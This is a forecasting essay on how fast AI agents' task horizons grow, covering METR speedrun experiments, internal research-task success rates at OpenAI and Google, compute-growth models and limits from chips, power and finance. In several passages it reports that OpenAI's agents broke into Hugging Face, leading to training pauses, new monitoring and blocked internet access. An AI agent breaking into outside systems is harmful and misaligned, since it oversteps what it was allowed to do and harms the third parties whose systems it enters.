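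METR then made six long runs with agents, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. The budget for each was up to $10,000. The results were:

| Model | Verified speed-up |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% |

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains turned out to be random noise when METR retested the final versions. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300. At $150 an hour, the upper figure would buy 22 hours of human work. The Decoder puts the total human effort on the contest at about $250,000, or nearly 1,700 hours at that rate. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to use in principle. He called one by GPT-5.5 the "coolest", but regarded most of the others as just changes to settings.

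METR explains the pattern by comparing optimization to picking apples. An agent that can only reach the low branches picks those apples faster than a person would, but a second run doesn't double the harvest because those branches are already bare. This is a problem for the reply that many agents can share a long project. Extra agents help when there is too much work for one, but not when they all lack the same skill.

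However, the experiment doesn't support the premise that unclear feedback is to blame. A training run takes under two minutes, so results on the speedrun are fairly quick to check, even though averaging out the noise requires many runs. Agents had the kind of feedback that RL uses and still ran out of ideas. They may have lacked the skill of inventing new methods, which people also find difficult, as the contributors' many failures show.

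The trend between models looks more encouraging. Models from August 2025 achieved nothing, while ones available less than a year later had expenditure horizons in the thousands of dollars. We can't calculate a doubling time from a rise that starts at zero, however, and METR tested none of the newer models such as Claude Opus 5. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost in most runs, partly because the setup was inefficient, though METR doubts that a better setup would have changed the horizons dramatically. METR also tested only agents working alone, and people who use agents well might make much faster progress than people or agents could separately.

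### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies' records of their own work are not artificial in the way benchmarks are. OpenAI published monthly success rates on internal research tasks in September 2026, Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and OpenAI extended its series in November. Naam uses these data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to estimate an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he adjusts for ambiguous or impossible assignments and for faults in the agents' tools.

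Naam compares these figures with horizons predicted from ECI scores. The predicted horizons are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's, which implies about six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high by the same standard.

Part of this gap may exist because METR measures how long newcomers take, while a company's internal estimates may reflect how long its own specialists would take. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten. Dividing by ten leaves a factor of 3.3 at OpenAI and 4.1 at Google, or about two doublings. So on a logarithmic scale, most of the gap could be due to what insiders have learned on the job, and learning on the job is one of the skills that critics say AI systems lack.

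Success rates for different kinds of work don't fit the argument neatly. Between August and October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). If unclear feedback were the main obstacle, communication should be among the hardest categories, since no program can check whether a message is clear. The lowest rate OpenAI highlights, 25%, is for writing inference and serving code, which is ordinary engineering but requires detailed knowledge of the company's systems.

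These categories may differ in typical task length, and mistakes in a written summary are easier to miss than a crash. OpenAI also reports that agents struggle with research judgment and with planning experiments. Still, the results suggest that a lack of knowledge about a particular project holds agents back at least as much as a lack of quick feedback.

### A lower level or a slower rate?

A short horizon on real work doesn't by itself mean that the horizon is growing slowly. Suppose it is 30 times shorter than the benchmark horizon but doubles just as fast. Because 30 is about 2^4.9, it is roughly five doublings behind. At 3.6 months each, real work will reach today's benchmark horizon in about 18 months. The benchmark will have moved on by then, but the delay will still be 18 months. If real work also improves more slowly, the gap keeps widening:

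| Doubling time on real work | Gap in one year | Gap in two years | Time to reach today's benchmark horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 30-fold | 30-fold | 18 months |
| 5 months | 57-fold | 109-fold | 25 months |
| 7 months | 92-fold | 283-fold | 34 months |

In the first case, forecasts based on METR's chart need a one-time correction of a year and a half. In the others, the forecasts become less accurate every year, so how fast the gap grows matters more than how large it is now.

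The length of time horizons often differs between domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) followed up on the original paper because the original's tasks came from a narrow range of fields. It found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software, partly because models have poor perception.

Naam argues that the gap on real work is widening, citing the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October. Growth looks much faster at lower success rates. From March to October, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose 2.9-fold on tasks of two to four hours and 3.6-fold on tasks of four to eight hours. On METR's curve with β = 1, the horizon grows in proportion to these odds, so the two increases imply doubling times of 4.6 and 3.8 months, close to the pace on METR's own tasks.

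Another check is how many months real work lags behind the benchmark. In March 2026, the estimated 50% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks was close to the one Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached on METR's tasks about 12 months earlier. By October, it was close to the one GPT-5 had reached about 14 months earlier, in August 2025. The lag grew by about two months, so real work nearly kept pace with the benchmark.

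At 80% success, the lag grew from about 12 months to 19, because the much rougher estimates stayed close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes in both March and October. Figures for those two months alone also can't show how much of the improvement came before June, when Naam's comparison begins.

### Could harder assignments hide progress?

METR gives each model nearly the same tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give agents and will probably choose harder ones as the agents improve. The agents' success rates could then stay flat even as their abilities grow.

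Suppose half the tasks researchers give to agents are familiar, with 75% success, and half are harder, with 25%, so the overall success rate is 50%. If the agents' horizon then doubles on both kinds, with β = 1, success rises to 86% on the familiar tasks and 40% on the harder ones. The overall rate would rise to 63% if the mix stayed the same. But if the share of familiar tasks fell from 50% to 22%, the overall rate would stay at 50% and the data would show none of the doubling, while a fall to 36% would hide half of it.

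A very small change in the mix of assignments can hide a full doubling of the 80% horizon, while hiding a doubling of the 50% horizon takes a large change. Suppose 15% of assignments are impossible as stated. To reach 80% overall, an agent must complete 94% of the others. With β = 1, its 80% horizon is then a sixteenth of its 50% horizon on sound tasks, rather than the quarter it would be if every assignment were possible. If the share of impossible assignments rises to 17.5%, the 80% horizon halves. At 20% it falls to zero, however capable the agent is. Naam adjusts for impossible assignments and says that the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much, but the growth of the 80% horizon depends on whether the share of such assignments stayed constant.

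Some evidence suggests that the work changed during this period. The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October, and the 90th percentile rose from $11,000 to $23,000. Some of this growth probably came from tasks that researchers would previously have done themselves. OpenAI also reports that documented work on safety and alignment increased by 77% from January to September. That work grew faster after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, so the increase overlaps with the months in which Naam finds slow growth.

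The bias could also run the other way. Researchers learn which jobs agents do well and how to explain them clearly, which raises success rates without any improvement in the model. Higher spending may mean researchers are running more attempts at the same tasks. Without figures on how the mix changed, it is unclear which effect is larger. OpenAI also changed its method between September and November, which makes comparisons between its two reports less reliable.

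OpenAI could settle much of this by testing each new model on a fixed set of past assignments, with their original files and instructions. Reporting monthly success rates for the same mix of categories and lengths would also help. If the 80% horizon on such a set starts at 16 minutes in October 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it should reach about 50 minutes by April 2027. If it is still near 20 minutes in April while METR's 80% horizon has tripled, progress on real work is slower, and harder assignments can't explain the difference.

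## Dependence on continued growth in compute

AI systems make fewer errors and learn new skills partly because developers keep using more compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown five-fold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Chip factories, power stations and investors can't support that pace forever. If horizons depend on it, doubling times will lengthen when it slows, however easy or hard long tasks turn out to be. The argument has three premises:

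- Horizons grow because compute grows. Developers use compute directly to train models, and indirectly to run the experiments that lead to better methods.
- Compute growth will slow within a few years.
- Nothing else will speed up enough to make up for it.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned the first premise into a short model. It starts by making the horizon h depend on effective compute:

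h = F(A × C)

Here C is training compute and A is a multiplier for algorithmic progress. The model then needs a rule for how A grows, and Whitfill and colleagues borrowed one from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^φ

E is experimental compute, and k, λ and φ are positive constants. More experiments speed up progress, but the A^φ in the denominator slows it down, because new ideas become harder to find as methods improve. A's growth rate stays constant only if A^φ grows as fast as E^λ, so it settles at λ/φ times the growth rate of experimental compute.

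The next step uses the historical record. Between 2019 and 2025 horizons grew at a roughly constant rate, and so did compute. Both can be true only if F is a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Writing the power as γ gives

growth of h = γ × (growth of C + λ/φ × growth of E)

Finally, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's research and development (R&D) compute. C and E then grow at the same rate as the total, and the equation becomes

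growth of h = γ × (1 + λ/φ) × growth of R&D compute

The factors multiplying the last term are constant, so the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, a four-month doubling time becomes eight months.

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so if compute grows five-fold a year, halving its growth rate means it grows by the square root of five, or about 2.2-fold, a year. Compute still more than doubles every year in that case, but task horizons grow at half their former rate.

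| Growth in compute per year | Horizon doubling time |
|---|---|
| 5-fold | 4 months |
| 3-fold | 5.9 months |
| 2.2-fold | 8 months |
| 1.5-fold | 16 months |

If compute growth slowed, doubling times wouldn't lengthen immediately. Models take time to train, and algorithmic progress would settle gradually at its new pace. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the gap between the old pace and the new one would halve in a matter of months. If compute stopped growing altogether, experiments would still produce better methods, but more and more slowly.

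### Testing the model on Llama and Qwen

If F is a power law, models built with the same methods should fall on a straight line when horizon is plotted against training compute, both on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes. They estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks, but they measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

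A single slope fitted to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (a "shared-slope" R² of 0.906). The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the balance between data and model size changed along with compute. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949 but didn't fully remove the levelling off.

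The estimated γ, the exponent relating horizon to effective compute, was 0.454. A tenfold increase in effective compute therefore makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute. Combining γ with METR's data gave an estimate of algorithmic progress of about 3.5-fold a year, similar to earlier estimates, but with an interval of roughly two-fold to 37-fold.

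This is decent evidence for the first equation but no evidence for the second, because the test holds methods fixed and so can't show whether experimental compute improves them. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the result decisive, since it rests on two families and there are hints of diminishing returns. When they allowed for diminishing returns, the fit improved slightly (R² of 0.972) and the predicted delays grew, with a one-week horizon arriving seven years behind the trend instead of two.

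The historical correlation between compute and task horizons can't show whether one depends on the other, because almost everything in AI has grown exponentially since 2019. Spending, staff and the number of users would all form straight lines on a log scale, similar to METR's trend in task horizons.

### The projection from OpenAI's spending plans

To predict dates with the model, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025 and extended the estimate to 2030 using the company's spending forecasts, as reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate. In this projection, compute grows at about its historical pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. From 2030, they held growth at its 2029–2030 rate.

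If growth in compute slows, the 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029. The 80% horizon reaches one month seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon starts several doublings behind, so more of its remaining doublings fall in the slow years. A slowdown hardly delays horizons that AI systems reach before it begins.

Reported horizons are well ahead of this projection. If horizons doubled every seven months and reached one month in 2029, they would have reached one week around 2028, even with no slowdown in compute. GPT-6 Astra reportedly had a one-week horizon in 2026. The projection therefore started from too slow a pace, and it is unclear why the pace changed. A compute slowdown could still lengthen doubling times, since it hasn't happened yet and its effect hasn't been tested.

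### Did compute growth speed up when horizons did?

If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, compute must have grown 1.75 times as fast on a log scale when the doubling time fell from seven months to four. Whitfill and colleagues note that OpenAI's R&D compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate up to 2025, which means compute grew about 3.3-fold a year. To match the four-month doubling time, compute growth should have risen to about eight-fold a year after 2024.

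Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates computing capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI's total grew 3.7-fold during 2024, from 103,000 to 386,000, and 4.5-fold during 2025, to about 1.7 million. These totals include inference for customers. R&D took about half of the compute in 2025 and a larger share in 2024, so R&D compute grew more slowly than the total. If its share fell from 70% to 50%, for example, R&D compute grew 3.2-fold in 2025.

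Epoch AI estimates that industry-wide growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips slowed from about six-fold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since. Chips sold in 2023 could have helped train models released in 2024 and 2025, so the earlier surge may explain part of the faster horizon growth. But horizons kept doubling quickly with the models released in 2026, well after the surge had ended.

Something else must therefore have contributed, such as the shift of compute towards RL or help from AI in research. METR concluded that compute scaling didn't cause the acceleration it found at Anthropic. What the other contribution was matters a great deal for the effect of a compute slowdown. Suppose the growth rate of compute halves from now on:

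| Why horizons sped up | Doubling time after compute growth halves |
|---|---|
| Each increase in compute now lengthens horizons more | 8 months |
| A separate source of progress, which continues | 5.6 months |
| A separate source of progress, which runs out | 14 months |

In the second and third cases, growth in compute accounts for the original 1.7 doublings a year and the other source for the remaining 1.3. A slowdown in compute then matters less than the model predicts, as long as the other source continues. If both slow at the same time, horizons grow more slowly than they did before 2024.

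### What the model leaves out

The model rules out a software feedback loop by assumption. Only experimental compute produces better methods, so a million AI researchers would add nothing without more chips to run their experiments on. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their result holds only until such a loop begins.

They also tried a version in which algorithmic progress depends on research staff as well as compute. Using earlier estimates for OpenAI, they gave labour about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic progress and let staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because compute still affects horizon growth through both training and experiments.

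Using the same numbers, if compute growth fell from five-fold to 2.2-fold a year, the effective research workforce would have to grow about eight-fold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to keep horizons on their old path. No company could hire at that rate. AI systems might be able to supply that much labour, but it would offset the slowdown only if labour can replace experiments to this extent. The main version of the model is based on the assumption that it can't.

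Developers might also change how they divide their compute between experiments and final training runs, which the model treats as fixed. Final training runs use a minority of R&D compute at OpenAI, and Whitfill and colleagues assume a tenth where they need a figure. A company short of chips could run fewer experiments and put more compute into one large model, which would lengthen horizons sooner but slow later progress. No standard split exists to compare against. Epoch AI examined the accounts of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai to see whether companies catching up with the frontier need fewer experiments, but only MiniMax's figures fitted that idea.

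### OpenAI's newer plans

OpenAI has changed its spending plans several times since Whitfill and colleagues made their projection. In February 2026 it told investors it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, well below the $1.4 trillion in commitments it had outlined in 2025 (National Technology News, *OpenAI cuts compute spending target to $600bn by 2030*). Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the figure had risen to $856 billion by July. She cautions that the new figure covers "computing power and infrastructure", so part of the 43% increase may be a change of definition.

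An upward revision brings the projected dates forward by an amount that depends on when OpenAI spends the extra money. Raising every year's compute by 43% would shift the horizon line up by about half a doubling without changing its slope. Each date would then arrive two months sooner if the horizon doubles every four months, or six months sooner if it doubles every twelve. Adding most of the money in 2029 and 2030 would have a larger effect, because the earlier plans had growth slowing in those years.

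OpenAI's planned spending on research compute grows only slightly in 2029 and falls in 2030. The company expected to spend $121 billion in 2028, according to Investor.bg's *Какво се крие зад финансите на OpenAI и Anthropic преди предстоящите IPO-та*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report on documents for investors from earlier in 2026. Instapundit's *HEY, BIG SPENDER* puts the planned spending at just over $25 billion in 2026, slightly more than the 2028 figure in 2029, and less than $100 billion in 2030 (the post has "million", evidently a slip). These plans predate the July revision.

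Epoch AI finds that AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. Applying that rate to the plan, and starting from four-month doubling, gives:

| Years | Growth in research spending | Growth in research compute | Horizon doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2028 | 2.2-fold a year | 3.3-fold a year | 4 months |
| 2028 to 2029 | almost none | about 1.5-fold | about 12 months |
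| 2029 to 2030 | falls by about a fifth | about 1.2-fold | about 2 years |

Growth of 3.3-fold is almost exactly OpenAI's historical pace. The company's own plans therefore imply about two more years of growth at that pace, followed by an abrupt slowdown.

By then, horizons may be much longer than a month. In the next table, horizons start at 40 hours in November 2026 and double every four months until the end of 2028. After that, they either continue at that pace or slow to one doubling a year.

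| 50% horizon | No slowdown | Slowdown from 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | mid-2027 | mid-2027 |
| One working year | autumn 2028 | autumn 2028 |
| Ten working years | late 2029 | 2031 |
| Forty working years | mid-2030 | 2033 |

The slowdown delays only the last two. In the 2025 projection, the slowdown delayed a one-month horizon by four years. Most of the change comes from faster horizon growth since then, not from OpenAI's bigger budget. If horizons had returned to doubling every seven months, they would still reach a working month early in 2028.

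Investor.bg also reports that OpenAI says it could reduce its training costs if it wanted to. Forecasts for 2029 and 2030 are plans meant to persuade investors, and a company would presumably revise them again if it found that larger models were still worth the cost.

### How fast the inputs are growing now

Developers have increased training compute by using more chips at once, using better chips, and training for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs and expects that runs could stop getting longer after 2027. A run that lasts too long is a poor use of money, since a rival who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake it.

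Without that third, five-fold annual growth would drop to about 2.9-fold. If experimental compute kept growing as before, only part of this slowdown would carry over to the task horizon. With Whitfill and colleagues' estimates for γ and algorithmic progress, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to about five months. Developers could avoid the slowdown by adding chips faster.

The five-fold figure is an average since 2020, with an interval of four-fold to six-fold, so it is weak evidence about 2026. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Companies now disclose so little that a slowdown in the growth of training compute could go unnoticed for some time.

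Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together spent $410 billion on capital expenditures in 2025, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026). They plan to spend about $750 billion in 2026, 83% more, and all four kept their plans in October even as Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in a day (The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026)). LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Bank of America thinks the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027. That would be another 55% increase.

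With 49% more performance per dollar, these budgets would buy about 2.7 times as much computing power in 2026 as in 2025, and about 2.3 times as much in 2027 as in 2026. So even an estimate at the top of Bank of America's range implies that growth would be about a sixth slower in 2027 than in 2026, on a log scale.

Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, took in $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October, 103% more than a year before. It forecasts about $130 billion for the next quarter. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) points out that the next quarter has an extra week. Revenue per week would therefore rise by only about 4%, whereas data-centre revenue rose 21% in the quarter to October. Companies often forecast cautiously, so the next results will be more informative than the forecast.

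### Frontier developers can outgrow the chip supply for a while

Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year, while the supply of new chips has grown 2.5-fold a year. Both trends can continue as long as frontier developers take a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably used less than half.

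The five companies have room to keep outgrowing the world total, but only for a short time. If their combined compute kept growing four-fold a year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise 1.6-fold a year. They would be using every AI chip in the world by mid-2027 if they started from half of the total, or by mid-2028 if they started from 30%. One company could keep growing at that rate for longer by outbidding the rest. OpenAI, for example, would not reach half of the world's supply until the end of 2028.

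Once frontier developers can no longer increase their share of the chip supply, their compute can grow only as fast as that supply. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if growth in both training and experimental compute slowed from five-fold to 2.5-fold a year, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to seven months, the pace that METR first reported in 2025.

### Electricity, memory and money

Power supply and construction time limit how many chips a company can run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's computing capacity drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that capacity tripled every year, it would reach about 17 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and 51 at the end of 2028, enough to power about 40 million American homes. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so work on the sites needed by late 2028 would have to start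 now.

The largest single sites are growing more slowly. The biggest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028, which implies growth of about 2.2-fold a year. Larger training runs will increasingly have to spread over several sites, but Epoch AI thinks the growth in training compute can probably continue through 2030.

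Memory chips are already scarce. In spring 2026, Samsung expected the gap between supply and demand for AI memory to widen in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026). Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mostly for memory in the coming years (Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026)). Such a shortage raises prices without stopping growth, so each dollar buys less additional compute than the 49% trend assumes. If performance per dollar improved by only 20% in 2027, the budgets above would buy 1.9 times as much compute instead of 2.3 times.

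Finance currently looks like the tightest limit. Bank of America's estimate for 2027 implies that the cloud companies would spend about $163 billion more than they take in. Five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and LaC News24 reports that Goldman Sachs expects a further $400 billion of borrowing in 2027. Some of Nvidia's customers can buy its equipment only with Nvidia's financial backing.

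OpenAI depends on outside money more directly. It raised $122 billion in March and is on track to use it up by 2028, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) puts its expected cash burn at $45 billion in 2026, about 80% above an earlier projection, and $40 billion in 2027. That would leave roughly $37 billion of the money raised in March for 2028. OpenAI's projected cash burn for that year was $85 billion in the documents described by Investor.bg.

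OpenAI needs a large new funding round, and investors have become somewhat less generous. It is now seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after aiming for at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, according to Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*. But OpenAI expects revenue of about $105 billion in 2027, roughly three times its 2026 revenue. If that happens, it could pay for much more of its research itself.

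Rough dates for each limit follow from these figures:

| Limit | When it could bind | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | 2027 | less compute per dollar |
| Share of the world's chips | mid-2027 to mid-2028 | growth falls to that of the chip supply |
| Finance | 2027 to 2028 | smaller budgets for training and experiments |
| Electricity and construction | 2028 | chips wait for somewhere to run |

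Only the tightest of these limits matters at any time, so their effects don't accumulate. If investors pull back, developers order fewer chips, and the shortages of memory and power ease. The date of each limit also depends on growth continuing until then, so a slowdown in 2027 would postpone the later limits.

### What falling chip rents mean

In late November, the rent on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30 to 40% within a few weeks. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), citing The Information, attributes the fall to higher borrowing costs, delays in building data centres, and a new American export order that left surplus chips in the United States.

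The effect of a fall in chip prices on horizons depends on its cause. An order restricting exports moves chips from foreign buyers to American ones, which makes experiments cheaper for American developers in the short run. Construction delays leave chips with nowhere to run, so a low price doesn't mean that compute is plentiful. Higher borrowing costs reduce what developers can afford.

SpaceX cut its rates for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip-hour to between $10 and $12, but Elon Musk said that prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising. Two weeks earlier, Nvidia had reported that customers were renewing contracts for its older Hopper chips at up to twice the original rate. A few weeks of mixed prices are weak evidence of a lasting downturn. If rental prices stay low, though, the companies that rent out chips will earn less and order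 fewer, and the growth of compute will slow after a delay of a year or more.

### Pauses shift the line, and limits on growth tilt it

Developers can also slow down deliberately. In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped RL training for two weeks on the models it intended to release. It was still holding back its largest planned RL run when it announced this, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" (quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). In late September it stopped training its newest models again, then resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked during training (UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*). Anthropic wrote in August that it had paused its riskier RL environments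 for several weeks.

A single pause delays progress without changing its later pace. OpenAI's two pauses in RL training lasted about three weeks in total. If the horizon doubles every four months, losing three weeks leaves it about 11% shorter on any given date than it would have been, a difference far too small for METR to detect. The loss may be even smaller, because researchers can use some of the idle chips for other work.

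Repeated pauses in training lengthen the doubling time. The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов* reports that OpenAI expects there may be more. If a developer whose horizon doubles every four months lost two weeks in every quarter, its doubling time would rise to 4.7 months.

New safeguards also add a lasting compute overhead, but its main effect is a one-time delay. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers. If all R&D needed 20% more compute, a developer would fall about a month behind at four-month doubling and then advance at the same rate as before. If the overhead rose with each generation of models, it would take a growing share of compute and the delay would keep growing.

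METR dates models by their release, so a company that finishes a model and holds it back also delays the measured trend. The company may still be progressing as fast as ever internally, and the measured trend will catch up as soon as the company releases that model or a better one.

Task horizons have shown little sign of growing more slowly since October. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, its spending has accelerated, and METR's November update reportedly put the doubling time at 3.6 months. But developers had largely trained the models in that update before the pauses, so the first half of 2027 will be a better test. More interruptions are also plausible, because METR and Redwood Research said on 23 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

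A coordinated limit on growth in compute would have a much larger effect than any pause so far. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Neither company has announced a cap on compute, and The Insider reports that President Trump plans no restrictions.

The effect of a cap on compute would depend on what it covered. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, holding all R&D compute to 2.2-fold growth a year would lengthen the doubling time from four months to eight. Freezing the size of training runs while experiments kept growing would lengthen it to about nine months. Horizons would still grow because better methods would continue to make each run more productive. A cap on training runs alone is more likely, because regulators could check the size of a run more easily than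 the total compute spent on thousands of experiments.

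## Reinforcement learning and inference spending as a temporary boost

Compute didn't grow fast enough after 2024 to explain why horizons began to double more quickly, but developers did change how they divided it. Until then, nearly all of a model's training compute went into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. With reasoning models, developers added RL, at first on a tiny scale. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only about 9%. Developers can make such increases only until RL takes up a large part of the training budget. After that, RL can grow no faster than the budget does, and on this argument horizons go back to doubling about every seven months.

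RL taught models to reason at much greater length before answering, which improves their results, but the extra inference compute raises the cost of every task. If horizons grew because agents used more and more compute for the same work, growth should slow when agents become as expensive as people.

The first argument has already contributed to one good forecast. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on the RL phase of its R1 model, while leading developers often spent tens of millions on pre-training. Partly for this reason, Ege Erdil had predicted in the same newsletter that AI progress would speed up in 2025, and horizons did grow faster that year. The forecast of a slowdown assumes that the room to increase RL spending quickly will run out.

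### When RL catches up with pre-training

Suppose RL starts with a fraction s of the compute used for the rest of training. If RL compute grows by a factor of g a year and the rest by a factor of h, the ratio between them grows by g/h a year. The two are equal after

ln(1/s) / ln(g/h) years

If RL starts at 1% of training compute and grows tenfold a year while the rest grows threefold, RL compute will match the rest in 3.8 years. Developers initially scaled RL much faster. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much RL compute as o1 and released it four months later, which is equivalent to 1,000-fold growth a year.

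| RL at the start, relative to the rest | Growth of RL | Growth of the rest | Time until they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 3.8 years |
| 1% | 10-fold every five months | 4-fold a year | 13 months |
| 1% | 10-fold every four months | 4-fold a year | 10 months |
| 0.1% | 10-fold every four months | 4-fold a year | 15 months |
| 20% | 10-fold every four months | 4-fold a year | 3.5 months |

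Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimated in May 2025 that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the limit of total training compute "perhaps within a year" and then slow to the overall growth rate of about fourfold a year. Epoch AI knew little about OpenAI's spending but could still give a rough date, because at the o1-to-o3 growth rate, a tenfold error in RL's starting share of training compute moves the date by only five months.

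Early figures for RL compute as a share of pre-training compute varied widely. RL for DeepSeek's R1, which scored about as well as o1, used roughly 20% as much compute as pre-training. The share was under 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. However, Nvidia and Microsoft had first trained their models on worked solutions from other companies' reasoning models, so their low figures probably don't apply to the models that led the field. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on RL but working to raise this to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

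At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI presented a chart suggesting that it had used as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Toby Ord thought in October that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached that level but were probably close. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes programming software, used more compute for RL on its Composer 1.5 model than for pre-training the underlying model. Kantrowitz reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026) that Scale AI, which helps Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple train models, now works mostly on RL.

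This evidence is scattered, and the largest developers don't disclose how they split compute between pre-training and RL. But RL compute can't have kept growing at the o1-to-o3 rate. If it had matched pre-training compute in early 2026, ten more months at that rate would have made it 100 times as large. The period when RL was cheap to scale has therefore probably ended, or nearly ended, at every leading developer.

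RL may fill the budget even earlier than a count of operations suggests. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips run at 5 to 20% of peak speed during RL and 15 to 35% during pre-training. At those speeds, the same number of operations takes roughly twice as long in RL, so RL costs as much as pre-training with only about half as many operations.

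RL compute can keep growing after it reaches parity with pre-training, but growth becomes expensive. A company could double its RL compute without spending more by giving up pre-training altogether, and it could also take compute from experiments. Either would be a one-time gain and would sacrifice work that also improves models.

### How much capability RL buys

The argument holds only if RL compute caused the faster growth, and Ord has tried to measure its effect. Before RL, developers relied on scaling up pre-training. According to Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative), OpenAI scaled up pre-training about a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. It then scaled pre-training up another tenfold for GPT-4.5, but soon retired that model.

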